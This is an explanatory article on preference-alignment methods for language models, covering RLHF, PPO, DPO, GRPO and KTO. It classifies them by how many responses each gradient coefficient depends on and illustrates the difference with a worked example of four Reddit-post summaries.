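# Point-wise, pair-wise, list-wise and training-free methods of preference alignment

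## What does it mean to align a language model with preferences?

Preference alignment means changing a language model's outputs so that people, or an automatic judge standing in for them, prefer the new outputs to the old ones. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, define preference learning as turning one model into another whose responses people prefer. Alignment is needed because pre-training teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, mostly from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

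Their remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The team at OpenAI first trained a model on demonstrations written by people, then collected human judgements of its outputs, then trained it further to produce the kind of output people had preferred. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. RLHF is now only part of the training that follows pre-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places preference tuning beside training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Developers can now choose among many preference-tuning methods, which share a small set of concepts but differ, among other things, in whether they update the model using one response, two or a whole list, or make no update at all.

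### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes as the basic units of text that a tokeniser produces. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program generates a response by picking a token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating until the response ends.

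It follows that the model assigns a probability to every complete response *y* to a prompt *x*, including responses that nobody ever samples. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the response token at position *t*, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of response tokens before it, and |*y*| is the number of tokens in the response. θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The symbol π comes from reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the term to text. The prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the language model being trained is the policy.

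Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A summary of thirty tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Its log-probability, about −36.1, is easier to work with (logarithms are natural throughout). Each additional token adds a log-probability that is zero or negative, so longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities. Since the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one, training can make one response more likely only by making others less likely.

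A response with a high log-probability is not necessarily good. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured how often human labellers preferred the summary with the higher log-probability under models trained on demonstrations. For pairs of summaries from a model already trained with human feedback, the rate was 50% or lower, no better than chance.

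### Supervised fine-tuning and the reference model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's weights to raise the log-probability of each token in those responses. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this. Stiennon and colleagues used a cheaper source, Reddit, where people who write a long post often add a summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). After filtering, they kept 123,169 posts with their summaries and trained the model to predict the summary from the post.

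SFT trains the model to imitate demonstrations, which gives it the right format and a decent level of quality. But Stiennon and colleagues note that the objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice of one synonym over another. It also pulls the model toward every demonstration in the data, including the poor ones. Preference training can work on the response as a whole and, as Lambert points out, can show the model what to avoid. In the Reddit experiments, human judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the summaries written by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained by SFT alone.

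After this stage, developers also freeze a copy of the SFT model to use as the *reference model*, written π_ref. The policy usually starts preference training identical to the reference model, which then serves as a fixed point for measuring how far the policy has moved. Sometimes no suitable SFT model exists. For one dialogue dataset in *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had only human choices between responses, so they made a reference model by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the chosen responses.

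### Three forms of preference label

The simplest kind of label is a rating of a single response. For example, a reader gives a summary six out of seven, or presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, labellers gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction.

Labellers can choose between two responses without rating either on a scale. Those working for Stiennon and colleagues saw a Reddit post with two summaries and picked the better one. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons, and much later work on summarisation uses them.

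A ranking puts several responses to the same prompt in order. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine responses at a time, partly to speed up the work, since a person who has read the prompt once can judge many answers to it. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. A ranking can also be partial. Ziegler and colleagues asked people only to pick the best of four texts, which leaves the other three unordered.

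Scores for four responses give a ranking, unless some scores tie, and a ranking gives a choice between each pair. But the scores can't be recovered from rankings or pairwise comparisons because, as *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes, neither records how much better one response is than another. Each form of feedback also makes different assumptions about the labelers and the data they see.

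Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many methods use a *reward model*, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It is trained so that this number predicts the human labels. During policy training, the reward model scores the responses in place of human labellers, because the policy produces far more of them than people could read.

### Raising reward without drifting too far

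With these parts in place, the standard aim of preference alignment fits in one line:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The left-hand part is the average reward. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and 𝔼 denotes an average over the prompts and the policy's own responses to them. The maximisation is over θ, the policy's weights.

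The right-hand part is the price of moving away from the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The term in brackets is the *log-ratio* of a response. It is positive if the policy gives the response more probability than the reference model does, negative if it gives less, and zero if the two probabilities are equal. The average log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the two models are identical on that prompt. The divergence grows quickly when the policy often produces text to which the reference model gives almost no probability. The positive number β sets how heavily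 divergence counts against reward. With a very large β the policy stays close to the reference model, and with a β close to zero it maximizes reward with almost no regard for divergence.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against the same reward model with different values of β, the penalty's weight, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with ones people had written. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the labellers' preference for them fell even though the reward model still predicted gains, and eventually the predicted scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. It also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single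 stock answer. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on writing style, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style.

The right β depends on the scale of the reward, so no theory gives its value. Rafailov and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 when training a model to write positive film reviews. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on a later training method, used 0.05 in its Reddit summarisation experiments. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the starting model, so in some experiments they set a target distance and let β vary during training.

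### The implicit score

The objective has an exact solution on paper. For a given reward, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and divide by *Z*(*x*) so that everything adds up to one again. Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round and solved it for the reward:

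$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out as soon as one compares two responses to the same prompt. What remains is β times the log-ratio. Computed for the current policy in place of the ideal one, this quantity is the *implicit score* of a response:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

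The implicit score lets any policy rate responses without a separate reward model. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every response scores zero. Later, the scores show which responses training has made more likely and which less. If the policy optimizes the objective, the differences between implicit scores equal the differences between rewards, so a mismatch means the policy is not yet optimal.

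### One post, four summaries

Stiennon and colleagues reproduce a short Reddit post in which a twenty-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, which is tomorrow. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and does not know what to bring or do there. Suppose a partly trained policy samples four summaries of this post, a judge gives each a quality label between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1.

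| | Summary | Quality label | Log-ratio | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First date ever tomorrow, cycling to the beach. Nervous. What should I bring, and what should we do? | 0.9 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | Asked a girl out and I'm so nervous and excited, any tips at all would be great, thanks! | 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C | Going to the beach tomorrow. What should I bring? | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0 |
| D | My girlfriend of three years is taking me swimming. | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |

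Summary A covers the post, B leaves out the beach, C leaves out the date, and D is false. The log-ratios measure how much training has changed each summary's probability so far. A is now about seven times as likely as under the reference model (e² ≈ 7.4), and B is about 148 times as likely. C's probability is unchanged, and D's has fallen to a little over a third of its former value. The log-ratios alone don't determine whether A or B is now more likely, because that also depends on their probabilities under the reference model.

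If the labels serve as the reward, they also give a rough estimate of the objective, since there are only four samples. The average reward of the four summaries is 0.525. The average log-ratio is 1.5, which at a β of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.15, so the objective for this prompt is about 0.375. The penalty for each response is its implicit score, and subtracting it from the reward leaves 0.7 for A (0.9 − 0.2) and 0.1 for B (0.6 − 0.5).

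The labels give the order A, B, C, D, while the implicit scores give B, A, C, D, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and only A and B are reversed. This is a sizeable error. The ideal policy would multiply the reference model's odds of A against B by about 20, because a reward gap of 0.3 divided by 0.1 gives 3, and e³ is roughly 20. Training has so far divided those odds by about 20 instead.

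B's probability has grown far too much compared with A's, and the next update has to correct this. It is not obvious how, because B is a passable summary with a label of 0.6, better than two of the other three. A point-wise method would work from one summary at a time, a pair-wise method would compare A with B, and a list-wise method would consider all four at once. A training-free method would have to address the problem without changing the weights.

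## How does the number of samples classify an algorithm?

The terms point-wise, pair-wise and list-wise come from learning to rank, a branch of machine learning that many search engines use to order documents by their relevance to a query. The training data consist of queries, each with a set of documents and a judgement of how relevant each document is. Training produces a function that scores each document, and the engine sorts documents by score. The three terms describe how training uses the judged documents.

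A point-wise method trains the function to predict the relevance label of one document at a time. A pair-wise method takes two documents for the same query and trains the function to give the more relevant one the higher score. A list-wise method takes all the judged documents for a query and computes one error for the whole ordering. In *Learning to Rank* (2007), Cao, Qin and colleagues called existing methods the "pairwise approach" and proposed the list-wise one, arguing that training on pairs ignores the fact that a ranking is a prediction about a list. In web search, for example, swapping the first two results does more harm than swapping the 41st and 42nd, but each swap puts just one pair in the wrong order. A 2008 follow-up, *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, reported that list-wise methods had usually done better in earlier experiments but still lacked an adequate theoretical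 foundation. Tie-Yan Liu, a co-author of the 2007 paper, sorted ranking algorithms into all three groups in his 2009 textbook *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval*, using as one criterion the loss function, which is the quantity that training minimizes.

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues at Google, 2024) applies the scheme to language models. The prompt replaces the query, the sampled responses replace the documents, and the implicit score replaces the relevance score. The analogy is limited because a search engine ranks existing documents and shows the user many of them, whereas a language model has to write its response and the user normally reads only one. The order of the third-best and fourth-best responses therefore doesn't directly matter to the user, and learning it is worthwhile only if it helps the model write better responses.

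### One formula for the update

Training changes the model's weights in many small steps. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on training models to solve mathematical problems, wrote the steps of several methods as one formula, which Gao and colleagues adopted as the basis of their classification:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} c(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

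The last factor is the gradient of a token's log-probability, a list of numbers with one entry for each weight in the model. Changing the weights in the direction of this gradient raises the token's log-probability fastest. The direction depends only on the model and the text, not on anyone's preferences.

The number *c* in front of it is the gradient coefficient. The step makes the token more likely if *c* is positive and less likely if *c* is negative. If *c* is zero, the token has no effect. Doubling *c* doubles the token's contribution to the update. The sum runs over all the tokens in the response, and dividing by the length |*y*| keeps long responses from dominating the update. The average 𝔼 now covers both prompts and responses from a data source 𝒟, which may be a fixed dataset or the policy itself.

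Preferences can therefore affect training in two ways: through the choice of responses in 𝒟 and through *c*. Shao and colleagues trace *c* back to a reward function, which judges the response, and an algorithm, which turns the judgement into a number. The reward function can be a person's choice, a rule or a reward model. Their table and appendix give these entries for five common methods:

| Method | Source of the responses | Source of the judgement | Gradient coefficient |
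|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | A dataset of demonstrations | Human selection | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The SFT model | A rule, such as a check of the final answer | 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is not |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | The SFT model, two per prompt | Human preference, or a rule in mathematics | $\sigma(\hat r^- - \hat r^+)$ for the preferred response, and minus that number for the other |
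| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | The current policy | A reward model | $A_t$ |
| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | The current policy, *G* per prompt | A reward model | $\hat A_t + \beta\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$ |

In the DPO row, $\hat r^+$ and $\hat r^-$ are the implicit scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number *z* to a value between 0 and 1. The coefficient is large when the policy scores the rejected response above the preferred one, and shrinks as the policy learns to score the preferred one higher. In the last two rows, $A_t$ and $\hat A_t$ are the advantage, or how much better a response did than expected. PPO estimates the expectation with a separate trained network, and GRPO estimates it from the rewards of the other responses in the group. The second term in the GRPO row pulls the policy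 back toward the reference model. It is negative for tokens that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does, but never falls below −β, and Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04.

Some of these entries are simplified. The PPO and GRPO entries assume a single policy update after each round of sampling, as in the DeepSeekMath training run. With several updates per round, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, so both methods correct for this and limit the size of the correction. The DPO entry follows from the usual DPO loss, which first sums the log-ratios over the whole response, so all its tokens share one coefficient (apart from a constant factor β). Shao and colleagues instead write the loss token by token, averaging over the length of each response.

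### Counting the responses behind a coefficient

Gao and colleagues classify a method by the number of samples it needs to compute the gradient coefficient. Point-wise methods need only one response. They include rejection-sampling fine-tuning, PPO and KTO, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Pair-wise methods, such as DPO and its many variants, need two responses to the same prompt. List-wise methods need a whole list of responses. Gao and colleagues place GRPO in this group, along with RRHF and PRO, which learn from ranked responses. Training-free alignment, the fourth family, has no gradient coefficient, so this rule doesn't apply.

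The rule classifies a method the same way at any batch size, although Gao and colleagues make this less clear when they elsewhere describe their criterion as the data required for each model update. Training programs usually process many prompts together. A batch might contain 64 prompts with one response each, and the program averages the 64 gradients before it changes the weights. The method is still point-wise if the program can compute each coefficient without using the other 63 responses.

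A simple test is to keep one response fixed and change the others. For example, summary B of the Reddit post has a quality label of 0.6 and an implicit score of 0.5. Under rejection sampling with a pass mark of 0.55, B's coefficient is 1 regardless of the other summaries. Under DPO, B's coefficient depends on the summary it is paired with. It is −0.57 against A, which has a higher label, and +0.38 against C, which has a lower one.

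Under GRPO, a summary's advantage depends on the rewards of the whole group. With the four labels as rewards, B's label is slightly above the average of 0.525, so B has an advantage of +0.26. If another summary with a label of 0.9 replaced D, the average would rise to 0.725 and B's advantage would drop to −0.70. Training would then make B less likely, even though neither B nor its label would have changed.

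### Why the older divisions fall away

Earlier surveys mostly divided the methods into reinforcement learning, which needs a reward model to score new responses during training, and supervised learning, which includes DPO because it trains on stored preferences. Gao and colleagues object that this division separates methods with the same underlying aim. All five rows of the table fit one formula, and each method can treat the same bad response differently. Rejection sampling would discard the false summary D, which amounts to giving it a coefficient of zero. DPO would mark it as the loser of a pair, and PPO would give it a low reward.

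Gao and colleagues also reject the division into online and offline methods, because the same algorithm can run in either setting. Online training gets feedback while the policy is learning, and offline training uses feedback collected in advance. In their pseudocode for preference learning, this choice affects only how the program gets its data. An online program samples responses from the current policy and has them judged immediately, while an offline program reads stored responses and judgements, and both then call the same update.

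Developers usually run DPO on stored pairs, but they can also sample two fresh responses from the current policy, have a judge pick the better one and put the pair into the same loss. The data are then on-policy, but the method remains pair-wise because the coefficient still depends on two responses. Researchers also disagree about which methods count as online. Some call even RLHF offline if its reward model stays fixed during training, since a fixed model can't fully represent human judgement. Gao and colleagues treat the reward model's scores as live feedback and call RLHF online, though they still call DPO offline in their appendix, presumably because people usually run it on stored pairs.

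The source of the data still has a large effect on results. Shao and colleagues compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which learns from the SFT model's responses, with an online version that samples from the current policy. Both give each response a coefficient of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so both are point-wise. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the two versions performed about equally well early in training, when the policy still resembled the SFT model. Later, the online version scored clearly higher on two mathematics benchmarks.

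GRPO did better still in these experiments. Shao and colleagues credit its coefficient, which varies with the reward and can penalise wrong answers. But they also replaced the correctness rule with a reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the coefficient's effect.

### Three counts that can disagree

There are at least three places to count responses: in the label, in one term of the loss, and in the coefficient. SFT has one response in all three, and DPO has two. For PPO, people typically compare two or more responses to produce the reward model's training data, but PPO's own loss takes one response at a time. Pairwise labels therefore don't make PPO a pair-wise method.

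Published classifications disagree about whether RRHF is pair-wise or list-wise. The method starts from a list of responses ranked by a reward model. Its loss penalizes each pair in which the policy gives the worse response a higher probability than the better one. The loss also includes an ordinary fine-tuning term. Gao and colleagues call RRHF list-wise, though they acknowledge it keeps pair-wise contrasts. Liu and colleagues describe it as a pair-wise objective that uses list-wise data.

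Each description is correct, but they are based on different counts. RRHF's labels cover a list, each penalty involves two responses, and the total push on one response depends on all the pairs that include it. Suppose that the policy's probabilities, like its implicit scores, reverse only A and B. The other five pairs then add no penalty, so the ranking part of the loss pushes A up and B down but does not push C or D.

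If a program applies DPO to all six pairs in this example and adds up the results, each summary's total coefficient also depends on the whole list. The rule of Gao and colleagues doesn't specify whether to count the responses that affect one term or those that affect the total.

LiPO-λ, the main method Liu and colleagues propose, suggests a sharper boundary. It also adds up terms for pairs, but each pair's weight depends on where the two responses stand in the policy's current ranking of the whole list. If C moves from third place to first, the weight on A and B can change, whereas RRHF's term for A and B does not depend on C. Liu and colleagues therefore call LiPO-λ list-wise "even though the formula can be written in terms of pairs".

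| Method | Responses behind a label | Responses in one loss term | Responses behind a coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO | Typically 2 or more, in the reward model's training data | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| RRHF | The whole list | 2 | 2 for each penalty, the whole list in total |
| LiPO-λ | The whole list | 2, with a weight from the whole list | The whole list |

GRPO poses a similar difficulty, since its coefficient needs the whole group but its loss then handles each response separately.

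A loss can also depend on comparisons through its labels. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt, had a model compare them all with one another, and labelled each response with its average probability of winning. One of the losses they tested trains the implicit score of each response to match its label. They call this loss point-wise because each term involves one response and one label. But a response's label would fall if the other responses in the list were stronger, and its coefficient would change as a result, so the loss is point-wise only if one takes the labels as given.

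Gao and colleagues classify Chain-of-Hindsight as pair-wise because it places a good and a bad response in the same context during fine-tuning, with prompts to tell them apart. Ordinary fine-tuning on such a text would give every token it trains on a coefficient of 1. Under a literal reading of the rule, the method would then be point-wise, even though the model learns from a contrast between two responses.

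### Other ways to sort the same methods

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, instead sorts methods by how they model human preference, how they keep the policy near its starting point, and the distribution of the data.

The second axis separates methods that use the same number of samples. DPO and SimPO both compare two responses, but DPO measures each against a reference model. SimPO has no reference model. It compares the responses' average log-probability per token and sets a margin by which the preferred response's average should be higher. SimPO therefore needs fewer computing resources and is less likely to favour long responses.

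The first axis groups together methods that use different numbers of samples. Raheja and Pochhi list PPO, DPO and GRPO under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. This model can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Moving from two responses to a list doesn't help represent them if the scores still come from a Bradley-Terry model. However, whether GRPO belongs in this group depends on its reward, because a program that checks mathematical answers doesn't model human preference.

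Raheja and Pochhi's third axis restores the distinction between online and offline methods. A dataset has good *coverage* of a policy if the responses it would produce are reasonably common in the data. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem that offline methods such as DPO need coverage of every policy to be sure of reaching the best one, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage of only the best policy. This is because an online method can produce a response that is missing from the data and have it judged, while an offline method gets no signal about that response.

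The three axes are useful, but the claim that they predict how training fails is harder to accept. In its introduction, the preprint attributes mode collapse, where a policy keeps producing much the same response, to a penalty that is too strong, but its table of failures attributes it to one that is too weak. The preprint also presents all its methods as cases of one general objective, but that objective contains a preferred and a rejected response, while its formula for KTO needs only one response at a time.

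*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey posted in August and not yet peer-reviewed, classifies alignment by the feedback used. Ordinal feedback ranks responses, cardinal feedback scores them, and linguistic feedback consists of edits, demonstrations or comments. The survey also distinguishes feedback by who or what gave it, whether it concerns one turn or several, and whether it applies to the whole response or to single steps.

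Classifying algorithms by the number of samples leaves out much of the detail in the feedback. A rating of three out of seven and a written comment both concern one response, but a reviewer can use only the comment to explain that summary C leaves out the date. According to the survey, developers often reduce such comments to a score or a choice between two responses, and so lose information. The number of samples also doesn't show how detailed the rewards are. In the DeepSeekMath experiments, GRPO did better with rewards for each reasoning step than with one reward for the final answer, although both versions compare a group of responses.

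Richer feedback is not always worth the extra effort of collecting it. The survey analyses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people compared the same responses, scored them and explained their choices. One person's choice between two responses contained most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and scores and comments added little. This test favours simple choices because the majority's choice is made up of them. Comments were more useful for explaining how strongly someone preferred a response and why people disagreed.

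For each kind of feedback, the survey then divides the methods by whether they use a reward model. This division is close to the old split between reinforcement learning and supervised learning, which Gao and colleagues had set aside.

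## What can a method learn from one response at a time?

A point-wise update starts from a single response and its label. The simplest point-wise methods use the label only to choose which responses to imitate. PPO compares a score with a prediction of that score, KTO learns from both good and bad responses, and two more recent methods treat the score as a target for the policy's probabilities. All but the simplest methods need a substitute for the missing second response, such as a trained network, an estimate from other prompts or a set of precomputed scores.

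### Imitating the responses that pass

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples responses from a model, keeps those that pass a test, and fine-tunes the model on them as if people had written them.

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers and kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there, so that hard questions also produced training data. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), Yuan, Yuan and colleagues described a method abbreviated as RFT. They sampled many solutions to each problem and kept correct ones that used different calculations, so the model saw several ways to reach the same answer. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward model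 instead of an answer key to score several responses to each prompt. It then fine-tunes the model on the best response and has the improved model write the next batch.

With a pass mark of 0.8, only summary A of the Reddit post passes, so it gets a coefficient of 1. B, C and D all get a coefficient of zero, so the update doesn't depend on how bad each one is, even though B is acceptable and D is false. Summary C shares the question "What should I bring" with A, so training on A could also make C more likely.

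RAFT is hard to classify. Gao and colleagues treat rejection sampling as point-wise, which is correct if the pass mark is fixed. But if the program keeps only the best of several responses, adding a summary with a label of 0.95 would reduce A's coefficient from 1 to 0. RAFT's filter therefore compares a whole list, even though the fine-tuning step handles one response at a time.

### PPO: a score against a prediction

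OpenAI researchers published proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in 2017 as a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it became the standard way to train the policy in RLHF. PPO is a policy-gradient method. The simplest policy-gradient method uses the reward itself as the coefficient. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the current policy generated the responses, this method gives the same coefficients as rejection sampling.

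Raw rewards make training noisy. All four summaries have positive labels, so the program would make even the false summary D more likely whenever the policy happened to sample it. Over many samples the larger pushes on better summaries would outweigh this, but a batch contains few samples. Subtracting a baseline *V*(*x*), a guess at the average reward for the prompt, removes much of the noise. It doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to one:

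$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[V(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = V(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = V(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

With a baseline of 0.5, the coefficients are +0.4 for A, +0.1 for B, 0 for C and −0.4 for D. The program now lowers the probability of D instead of raising it.

A single response doesn't provide a baseline for judging its reward. A reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. PPO therefore trains a separate network, the critic, to predict the reward from the prompt and the text so far. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, explain that a critic is combined with a policy to reduce the variance of the gradient.

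The critic also helps divide credit among the tokens of a response. The reward model scores only the finished summary, but the critic makes a prediction at every token. In a simple version, the advantage of a token is the change in the critic's prediction when the policy adds it. As the policy writes "My girlfriend of three years", a good critic's prediction should fall, because the post describes a first date. Those tokens then have negative advantages, while later tokens may have advantages near zero.

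Because sampling is slow, PPO usually makes several updates with each batch of responses. To correct for the outdated samples, it takes the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled it, and maximises a clipped quantity:

$$\min\big(q_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(q_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad q_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

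Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.8 to 1.2 as an example of the usual range. With that range, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, its gradient is zero until the next round of sampling. The same happens once a token with a negative advantage has become 20% less likely. If an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the gradient, so later updates can correct it.

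Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round, but many rounds could still take it far from the reference model. RLHF therefore also subtracts each response's implicit score from its reward, which leaves 0.7, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 for the four summaries, with an average of 0.375. If the critic predicts that average, B's coefficient changes from +0.1 to −0.275. B's label is above average, but B's probability has risen so far above its probability under the reference model that the penalty outweighs this advantage.

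All this means PPO needs a lot of computing resources. A standard setup runs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic, and trains two of them. Raheja and Pochhi call PPO notoriously unstable and sensitive to its settings. Even the way the critic is connected to the policy can matter. In many implementations the critic is one extra layer on top of the policy, and training it also changes the policy's weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues got better results with a separate three-layer critic whose training didn't affect the policy. Shao and colleagues report that removing the critic greatly reduces the resources needed for training, and methods such as ReMax and GRPO do without one.

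### KTO: learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried PPO on stored responses, with a reward of +1 for each preferred response and −1 for each rejected one. This crude version did as well as DPO on every model they tested except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. It was sensitive to its settings, but the results suggested that labeling each response as good or bad might be enough, given a well-designed loss.

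The loss they designed, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), borrows from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain gains and losses. In that theory, people measure an outcome against a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, by a median factor of 2.25 in experiments with monetary gambles. The original value function uses powers, which make training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the S-shaped function σ:

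$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta z_0 - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The value of a desirable response rises with its implicit score, and the value of an undesirable response falls. The weights λ_D and λ_U control how much each kind counts, and *z*₀ is the reference point. Training maximises the average value by minimising the loss λ_y − *v*(*x*, *y*), where λ_y is the weight for that response's label. Differentiating the loss gives the coefficient:

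$$c = \pm\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big), \qquad u = \hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0$$

The sign is positive for a desirable response and negative for an undesirable one. The size is greatest at *u* = 0, where σ(*u*)(1 − σ(*u*)) is 0.25, and it shrinks in both directions, to 0.007 at *u* = 5 or −5. KTO therefore learns almost nothing from responses that the policy already handles well or gets badly wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this protects training from mislabelled examples, but admit that it could also make KTO neglect hard and important examples.

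Suppose that A and B have a thumbs-up, C and D have a thumbs-down, both weights are 1 and the reference point is zero. In units of β, the coefficients are +0.248 for A, +0.235 for B, −0.250 for C and −0.249 for D. KTO pushes B up almost as strongly as A because both have the same label and their implicit scores are still small. B's probability has already grown too much, but its coefficient would fall substantially only if that growth continued for much longer.

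In the full method, the reference point is the policy's divergence from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. A desirable response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio is above that average. If training raises the log-ratios of good responses indiscriminately, the divergence also rises and the value doesn't improve. The method therefore favours changes that are specific to what makes a response good.

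Estimating the divergence properly would require new samples from the policy, which KTO is meant to avoid. The program instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt. The average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative, becomes the reference point for the whole batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't use the matching pairs because people have often chosen those responses for being especially good or bad. The estimate is biased but takes little compute, and the program treats it as a constant when computing gradients.

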